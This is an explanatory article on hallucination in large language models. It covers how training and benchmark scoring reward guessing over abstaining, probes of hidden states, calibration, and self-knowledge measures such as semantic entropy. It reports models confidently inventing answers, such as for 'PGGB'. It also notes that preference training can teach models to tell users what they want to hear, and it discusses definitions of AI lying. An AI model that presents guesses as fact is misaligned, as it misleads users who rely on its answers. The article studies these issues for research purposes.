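# Hallucination in large language models: do models internally track truth, and do training rewards reinforce false answers?

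## Hallucination, training and what "knowing" means

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Much of what they produce is correct, but they also make things up in the same assured tone. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked all three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. In genomics, PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, a software pipeline that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) describe in *Building pangenome graphs*. ChatGPT's reply opened with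 a caution that the meaning depends on context, but then presented its invention as one of the most common meanings.

Such an answer is a hallucination, a plausible but false or made-up statement that a model presents as fact. All three chatbots could instead have given an abstention, a reply such as "I don't know" that declines to answer.

In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation and three different dates for his birthday, all of them wrong. The variation suggests that the model didn't copy these errors from its training data, because copied errors tend to stay the same. If much of the web repeats a misconception, the model will probably repeat it in every run. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) therefore distinguishes "confabulations", which are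 claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Consistency is only a rough guide to whether an error was copied, though, since a model could also invent an answer and repeat it.

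Many researchers also use "hallucination" to mean unfaithfulness to a supplied document. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article that correctly reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary of it that claims the agency rejected the vaccine. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between factuality (agreement with the world) and faithfulness (agreement with the prompt). An output can be faithful without being factual, as when a model accurately summarizes a false article.

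*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows or believes to be false and intends the listener to accept as true. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) says hallucinations are often "honest mistakes", but leaves open whether lies are a subclass of hallucinations or a separate category, because the field has no agreed definition. Whether a false answer is a lie or an honest mistake depends on what the model had available internally when it produced the answer and why it produced that answer anyway, not on how the answer is worded.

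### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, illustrate this with the fragment "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability as the next word and "aardvark" a low one. The training program compares the model's prediction with the word that follows in the source text, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that this word would get a higher probability next time. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. As OpenAI points out, no label marks any sentence as true or false; the model gets only examples of fluent language to imitate.

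The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, answered the same prompt with two sentences on Bush and his terms of office.

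Supervised fine-tuning is the first of those later stages. Developers keep training the model to predict the next word, but on a curated set of questions with good answers, and the model learns to reply to questions. These examples also affect how often it declines to answer.

The next stage needs a number that measures how good a reply is, and for most requests no formula for that exists. Developers therefore collect comparisons: people see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model is a model trained on such comparisons to predict which reply people will prefer. In the standard (Bradley-Terry) form it gives each reply a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

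1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two replies have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers either one, and a lead of one point raises a reply's chance to about 73%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates many replies and the reward model scores them. The score is the reward, the number that training tries to increase, so the training program adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

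This procedure doesn't require anyone to check facts. If a rater who doesn't know what PGGB means prefers a crisp expansion of the letters to "I don't know", the reward model learns that preference, and training passes it on to the language model. Lambert describes the reward signal as at best a proxy for the real objective, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that these methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear. Approval can also come directly from users, as with the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT. The existence of this mechanism doesn't establish how often raters actually favour confident errors, which is an empirical question.

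For some tasks, a program can judge the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, software compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and gives a reward if the result is right. Lambert dates the name to work on Tülu 3 in late 2024. DeepSeek R1, which made the method famous, used only about 5% of its training compute after pretraining, and that share has since grown in the most advanced models. An automatic check removes the rater's taste from the process, but it does not by itself make abstention worthwhile. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is then always the better policy.

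### Looking inside: hidden states and probes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, which a long series of layers revises. The list at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. Each layer also moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The prediction of the next token depends only on the last layer's hidden state at the last position, so anything that influences the prediction must reach that state. This is why researchers look for a truth signal in hidden states.

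The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one property, such as truth, from hidden states. To build one, they run a set of statements with known truth values through the model, save the hidden states, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. The probe never sees the statement itself. In the simplest version it computes a weighted sum,

score = w · h + b,

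where *h* is the hidden state and the training fixes the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If this works, *w* marks a truth direction, a direction in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate.

A probe may separate true statements from false ones by detecting something other than truth. If the false statements in the test set happen to contain rarer names, for example, a probe that detects rare names would appear to detect truth. A very flexible probe can even fit patterns in noise. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend simple probes and a control in which researchers assign the labels at random. If the probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, most of its success reflects its capacity to fit patterns.

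Studies in this literature often report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, a detector might rate how likely each answer is to be false, giving three false answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two correct answers 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a false and a correct answer, the false answer has the higher score in five (all but 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

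Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. A model might answer 50 questions at 90% confidence and get 35 right, then answer another 50 at 60% confidence and get 30 right. Its accuracy in the first group is 70%, 20 points below its confidence, while in the second group the two match. The average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error, which here is 10 points.

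Calibration and AUROC measure different things. A model that attaches 50% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right has perfect calibration, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration can also improve without any change in AUROC. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) rescaled models' confidence values to improve calibration, which doesn't affect AUROC because the ranking of the answers stays the same. Neither measure is a count of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could be wrong every time and still have no calibration error if it attached 0% confidence to every answer.

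### Three senses of "the model knows"

Some critics hold that it is misplaced to talk of language models knowing things, because a model only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of a process with the means by which it succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. A model trained to predict text could likewise come to track truth because doing so helps prediction. The argument seems to show that an internal truth signal is possible, but it is not evidence that any model has one, and Herrmann and Levinstein say they are open to the possibility that none does.

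"The model knows" can mean at least three things. The first is *self-report*, where the model, when asked how certain it is, gives a confidence that tracks whether its answer is right. The second is *decodability*, where a probe can read from the hidden states whether a statement is true or whether the model's answer is correct. The third and most demanding is *use*, where the model's computation draws on that signal when it answers, so changing the signal would change the answer.

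Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe shows a correlation between hidden states and a property, but not whether the model uses that property in its predictions. Barez and colleagues add that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

Self-report does not establish use either, even alongside a working probe. Imagine a model that expands PGGB into something invented. Shown its own answer and asked for its confidence, it gives 15%, and its figures are reliable across many such questions. A probe on the hidden state just before the answer also marks the answer as probably wrong. Researchers now subtract the probe's direction from the hidden states and run the question again. The model produces the same invention with the same probability. Self-report holds and so does decodability, but the signal seems to have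 had no influence on the answer. There is nothing contradictory in this, because the confidence question starts a new computation, which may read a signal that the first computation passed over. (The test is not airtight. As Barez and colleagues warn, a second copy of the information elsewhere in the model could also leave the answer unchanged.)

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this imaginary experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. They gave small models prompts that assigned a word to one label, inserted filler text, assigned another word to a second label and then asked for the first word. Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, often output the wrong word. When it failed with 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The model therefore often failed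 to use information that could be decoded from its last layer. But the task was artificial, the prompt supplied the answer, and the researchers did not ask the models how certain they were, so the result does not show that invented facts about the world arise in the same way.

A model can also use its internal confidence to decide whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. When they added a "high confidence" pattern to its hidden states, it abstained less often, and the opposite pattern made it abstain more. The prompt had urged caution and explicitly offered abstention, which few users do. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions in the same setting, too few for the researchers to include it in their analysis. So how clearly a model shows signs of using its confidence may depend on the instructions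 and on the model.

Do language models have an internal signal that separates what they have learned from what they are making up? And how do training rewards affect the expression of that signal in their answers? OpenAI figures from 2025 show why both questions matter. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Their shares of correct answers were nearly the same, but o4-mini made almost three times as many errors. The newer model may have a better internal signal of what it doesn't know, or its training may have led it to use a similar signal more when answering. Scores of this kind cannot distinguish between these explanations.

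## The mathematics of why models guess

Part of the explanation for hallucination may not require looking inside the model. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces false statements even when every sentence in the training data is true, and that the tests developers use to compare finished models then reward guessing. They published the argument as an OpenAI preprint in September 2025 and a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. They prove theorems for the claim about pretraining and support the claim about tests with a short calculation, a review of benchmarks (standard test sets) and an experiment.

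### Producing a statement and judging one

Producing a valid statement is in a sense harder than judging whether a given statement is valid, because producing one requires avoiding all the invalid alternatives. The theorems formalize this.

The analysis covers a finite set of plausible texts, which excludes gibberish. The valid texts form the set V, and the rest, which contain errors, form the set E. |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets. The training data come from a probability distribution *p* that never produces an error. The trained model is another distribution, *p̂*, which ideally resembles *p*. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to texts in E.

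Now imagine a quiz that asks of each text, "Is it valid?" Half of the items are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training distribution. The other half are errors, picked at random with equal chances. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to call a text valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The share of quiz items that this rule gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Theorem 1 then relates the two error rates:

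err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures the calibration of the model's probabilities, not of the confidence it states. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts that it individually assigns a probability above 1/|E| and the total probability the training distribution gives to those same texts.

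Suppose there are 100 people, and texts state only their birthdays, each person's equally often. With 365 possible dates, V contains 100 true statements and E contains 36,400 false ones. The training data cover 80 of the people, and the model gives each of those 80 true statements a probability of 1/100. The other 20 people account for the remaining 20% of statements, but the data don't reveal their birthdays, so the model spreads that 20% evenly over their 7,300 possible birthdays. Each gets 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400. The rule therefore rejects all 7,300, including the 20 true ones, which make up 10% of the quiz. Since the model gives the right total probability to the 80 statements above the threshold, δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate is at least 2 × 0.10 − 100/36,400, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model guesses in 20% of its statements and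 is right once in 365 guesses.

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Above the threshold, the rule's mistakes are false texts that it accepts. Each has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the quiz, but the model gives it a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that weight. Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the rule rejects. Their total probability in the training distribution is twice their weight in the quiz, and the model must place about the same total (to within δ) below the threshold. Valid texts can account for only a small part of the model's total, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

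δ should be small after pretraining, which minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log *p̂*(x) over the training texts. Suppose a developer multiplied every above-threshold probability by some factor, then rescaled all the probabilities to sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that, at a factor of 1, the loss changes with the factor at a rate whose size is exactly δ. If δ isn't zero, a slight adjustment to the factor would lower the loss, so training can still easily reduce it further, provided the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment.

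A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the model gives a probability of 1 to a reply that is much rarer in the training text, which makes its δ large. A second theorem extends the result to models that respond to prompts, with the same factor of 2 and corresponding correction terms.

### Facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes facts that follow from rules from "arbitrary" facts that don't. A model that has learned how numbers compare can work out that 572 < 120,523, but it can't work out who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday unless it has seen that fact. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. The proof assumes,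 roughly, that the statements missing from the data are on average equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) separates this result into two conclusions, that a calibrated model must hallucinate once the missing facts carry enough probability, and that its hallucination rate then approximately equals that probability.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data can be used to estimate how often a model will be asked about facts that don't appear there at all. I. J. Good published this method, which goes back to Alan Turing, in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are the only sighting of their species. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training set concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, about 20% of future birthday statements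 will concern people whose birthday isn't there at all. The model must err on these absent people, though with a perfect memory it could get everyone mentioned once right.

The newer work adds prompts and abstention, which the 2023 result did not cover, and derives the result on rare facts from the quiz. Suppose that each person's birthday is equally likely to be any of the 365 dates and is independent of everyone else's. Kalai and colleagues' "key trick" is to treat any birthday missing from the training data as if it were drawn after training, since the model can't depend on it. Whatever the classifier decides about that person's 365 dates, it will then be wrong on half of their share of the quiz on average. The true date carries half the weight and the false dates together carry the other half, so the classifier loses half whether it rejects every date or accepts every date. Accepting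 only some dates does no better on average, because each date is equally likely to be the true one.

So the misclassification rate is at least about half the probability of the missing facts, and doubling it, as in Theorem 1, gives back the whole. Replacing that unknown probability with its estimate, the singleton rate sr (the share of training examples whose question gets an answer only once in the data), gives

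err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which for birthdays is 364, and N is the number of training examples. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This approximation holds for very large datasets. With a billion examples and δ = 0, the formula gives a minimum of about 19%. With a million examples, the minimum is only about 8%, and with ten thousand, the formula gives no minimum above zero because the correction for chance exceeds 20%.

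Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem. A calibrated model abstains about as often as the training text does, and otherwise produces a date. Country capitals, by contrast, appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero. The lower bound on the error rate is then also close to zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

Miao and Kearns tested the 2023 bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). According to a summary in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), hallucination in their simulations varied with the novelty of the training set, as the theory predicts. But when they treated the bound as an equation and estimated each term's contribution, the coefficients shifted considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They also reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating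 models to give more probability to well-learned facts. This fits the theory, in which a large δ permits a low error rate.

Invented references are harder to explain. Authors, publishers and indexes repeat the details of a publication in many places, so few references should appear only once, yet references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their result gives no statistical reason for these errors and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. The later theory allows for this, because a model may also fail the quiz by representing a learnable pattern badly. One example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. It can't tell whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because it can't use the "She" or "He" at the start of the sentence. If both openings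 are equally common, it errs at least half the time. Letter counting may be a modern example. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, and in ten trials it counted two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out letter by letter before answering, correctly counted one.

### Guessing, penalties and the correctness threshold

None of this rules out a chatbot that never hallucinates. OpenAI's preprint describes one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. By Theorem 1 such a system must be badly calibrated, but a finished product doesn't have to be calibrated in this sense. Vempala, one of the four researchers, said in a talk on the OpenAI work that later training could in principle bring hallucinations down to zero. The second half of the argument is a proposed explanation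 of why it hasn't.

Accuracy scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best guess has a probability *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* on average, so it scores better than abstaining whenever *q* is above zero. For example, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. An answer now earns 1 with probability *q* and −L with probability 1 − *q*, for an average of *q* − (1 − *q*)L. This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when

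q > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold *t*. Answering scores better than abstaining when the probability of being right is above *t*. The table shows the results for a model whose best guess is 30% likely to be right.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for answering | Score for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 | 0 | Abstain |
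| 3 | 0.75 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 | 0 | Abstain |

A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstentions. If an error scores 0 and "I don't know" scores 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, just as with a penalty of 3. (The preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* comments that the basic idea isn't new, and Kalai and colleagues trace error penalties back to a 1970 paper. Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have used them. The researchers propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, and doing this in mainstream benchmarks rather than in separate hallucination tests. They want the penalty stated because the right one depends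 on the situation. An invented acronym does less harm than an invented load limit for a lift. If a test doesn't state its penalty, the model can only guess how cautious to be, and a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks that appeared on four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), MATH (competition mathematics), SWE-bench (software repairs that must pass a set of tests) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written questions). The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so an abstention could still score below a hallucination.

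The review covers only ten benchmarks, which the researchers chose for their prominence. One of the leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. HELM, the project behind another, also includes tests outside its main leaderboard for which "I don't know" is sometimes the correct answer. Still, the review shows that the benchmarks that attracted the most attention in mid-2025 gave models almost no credit for admitting ignorance.

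### An experiment with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether these scoring rules would discourage a developer from adopting a fix for hallucination. In February 2026 they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. The fix was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, then checked whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained.

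They ran the test once with no mention of scoring and once with the scoring rule in the question. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Scoring unstated, L = 0 (accuracy) | Scoring unstated, L = 1 | Scoring stated, L = 0 | Scoring stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
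| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

At L = 1 the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the error rates can be calculated from the table. When the scoring was not stated, the check cut Gemini's errors from about 28% of questions to 9%, GPT-5's from 44% to 14%, Grok's from 47% to 15% and Claude's from 30% to 20%. But it also lowered the accuracy of all four by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

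When the models were told the scoring rule, the check improved every score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). At a penalty of 0, the model was instructed always to guess, so when its answers disagreed it picked the better of the two instead of abstaining. The gains of one or two points there came from choosing between answers, not from admitting ignorance. At a penalty of 1, the check also raised all four scores when the models were not told of the penalty, so in this experiment penalising errors was enough to favour the check.

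Stating the rule changed the models' behaviour. Without the check, GPT-5's score at L = 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the rule, and Grok's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the check they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, or fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The rule made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above those levels. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, but the models may also have had a fair internal estimate of their chances and failed to act on it.

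The researchers caution that this wasn't a controlled comparison between models, because they used default settings and didn't equalise costs. They also concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A model could learn to abstain when test instructions include a penalty for wrong answers and still guess in ordinary use.

### How far the argument reaches

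The theory assumes that training data contain no errors and that users' questions resemble the training data. In practice, models can copy falsehoods from their data, and questions can differ from those data, so the researchers expect real error rates to be higher than their lower bounds. The theory doesn't measure these additional sources of error or estimate what share of actual hallucinations come from facts that appear only once in the training data.

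Calibration matters more, because the bound subtracts the miscalibration δ. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is 0.3, the bound falls below zero and is compatible with a model that never errs. There is a good argument that δ is small after pretraining, but none that it stays small after reinforcement learning, which optimizes a different objective. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before that stage and noticeably less so after it, though Kalai and Vempala point out that this isn't the kind of calibration in their theorem. The theorems therefore apply to base models. They explain where a chatbot's tendency to hallucinate might come from, but they don't set a minimum rate for chatbots.

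The claim about leaderboards has a different gap. The calculation describes what a test-taker should do to maximise its expected score, but leaderboards affect a model only indirectly, through developers who choose data, training methods and model versions partly by their scores. Kalai and colleagues assert that this happens throughout development but don't measure it. They didn't train or select models under two scoring rules and compare the results, and their benchmark review covers public tests, not the rewards that developers use in training. In its post on the work, OpenAI goes further and claims that models will "keep learning to guess" as long as the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses.

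Some of the evidence does not fit that prediction well. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and they fell while accuracy was the dominant measure. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half of SimpleQA, although the leaderboards had not changed. Developers evidently have other reasons to care about false answers. The evidence supports the claim that leaderboards favour guessing, but how much hallucination they cause is unknown. Training the same model with and without a penalty for errors would test the effect of rewards more directly.

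The theory does not address whether hidden states track truth, because its quiz classifier uses only the probability that the model assigns to a whole text. Two models with the same output probabilities have the same err, err_iiv and δ, even if a probe could read the truth from the hidden states of only one of them.

If an arbitrary fact such as a person's birthday is missing from the training data, the theory implies that no hidden state could mark the true date among the 365 candidates, because nothing the model has seen depends on it. The theory does allow a signal that the birthday is missing, and the proof contains an example. To show that their bound is nearly as high as it could be, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate. It memorises every answer in the training data and treats questions without a memorised answer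 differently, so it has a perfect record of what it has and hasn't learned. It still produces random dates for the missing birthdays, as often as the training distribution would produce an answer, because calibration requires this. Kalai and Vempala observed of their earlier result that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately. This is consistent with findings that models can often detect their own hallucinations.

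## What models say about their own certainty

If models can detect their own hallucinations, researchers may be able to tell from the models' outputs, without examining hidden states. They check by asking a model about its answers, or by asking it the same question many times and seeing whether the answers agree.

### Judging its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic base models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions and then judge their own answers. They showed the model the question again with its sampled answer as the "proposed answer" and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to option A.

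With no solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. On short-answer tasks, it improved further when the prompt also listed five answers the model had sampled for the same question. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers overall. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models, perhaps because a capable model's mistakes are more plausible.

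The model predicts P(IK), the probability that "I know", before it answers. To train it to do this, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict these labels. A user can't get P(IK) just by asking the model, because it takes extra training on questions with known answers.

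On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated the ones the model usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. The table shows how well it did on other tasks, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither version was trained on the math word problems.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
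|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Even where the ranking transferred, the probabilities could be badly off. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a constant 50% scores 0.25. In arithmetic, the version trained on trivia scored 0.194 despite its high AUROC, and adding the other tasks to the training lowered this to 0.042. In story completion, the version trained on trivia gave low probabilities to nearly everything and scored 0.431, worse than a constant 50%.

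Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, reflects what that particular model knows or only how hard the question is. They trained P(IK) in two models with different pretraining data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on those only A got right. So P(IK) contained some information specific to each model, but not much.

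P(IK) did respond to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the training had used only questions without accompanying text.

### Asking the same question many times

If a model has no stored answer to a question, its replies are likely to vary from run to run, as they did for the target of sotorasib. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* measures this variation by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and computing the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers are more spread out. A language model judges whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question, and those that do go in the same group. Without the grouping, "Paris" and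 "It's Paris" would count as different answers.

If *p_i* is the share of answers in group *i*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked in which year a town was founded. If all ten answers mean 1887, there is one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. If four answers mean 1887, three mean 1891 and three mean 1902, the entropy is

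−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36 ≈ 1.09 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. This is just below the maximum for three groups (ln 3, or about 1.10). Ten different answers would give 2.30. The example uses the "discrete" version of the method, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to them, and the two perform similarly.

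The researchers tested six open chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, sampling ten answers to each question. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for a simple probe on the model's final hidden states. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the ranking may differ for today's larger models.

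An AUROC of 0.79 is useful but far too low to eliminate hallucinations. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, whatever the method. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. The model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its errors to 5% by abstaining. It still had to withhold about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

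Some of the method's errors come from how it groups answers. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) adds that the groups can depend on the order in which the algorithm compares the answers, and proposes letting an answer belong partly to several groups. Questions with many right answers cause a different problem. If a model picks numbers at random when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, about three quarters of its answers will be right, yet their entropy will be high.

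Semantic entropy fails more seriously when a model repeats the same falsehood every time, because the entropy is then zero. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports false answers with low semantic entropy from Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, even on questions whose answers the models knew by the study's criterion. Both this study and *HACK* (2025) report more of these errors in Mistral models at a sampling temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and lowering it makes answers more alike whether or not they are true. The extra errors at 0.5 are therefore weak evidence of this failure, but the errors at 1 are harder to dismiss.

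Newer models probably make such errors too. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, which applies the same idea to two samples, still left many wrong answers, presumably because the models had often given the same wrong answer twice. So when a question has one right answer, disagreement between a model's answers is good evidence that it doesn't know the right one, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it does.

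### Stated confidence in recent models

A user can also ask a model to give its confidence as a percentage. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) that, across eleven models from 2024 and 2025, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

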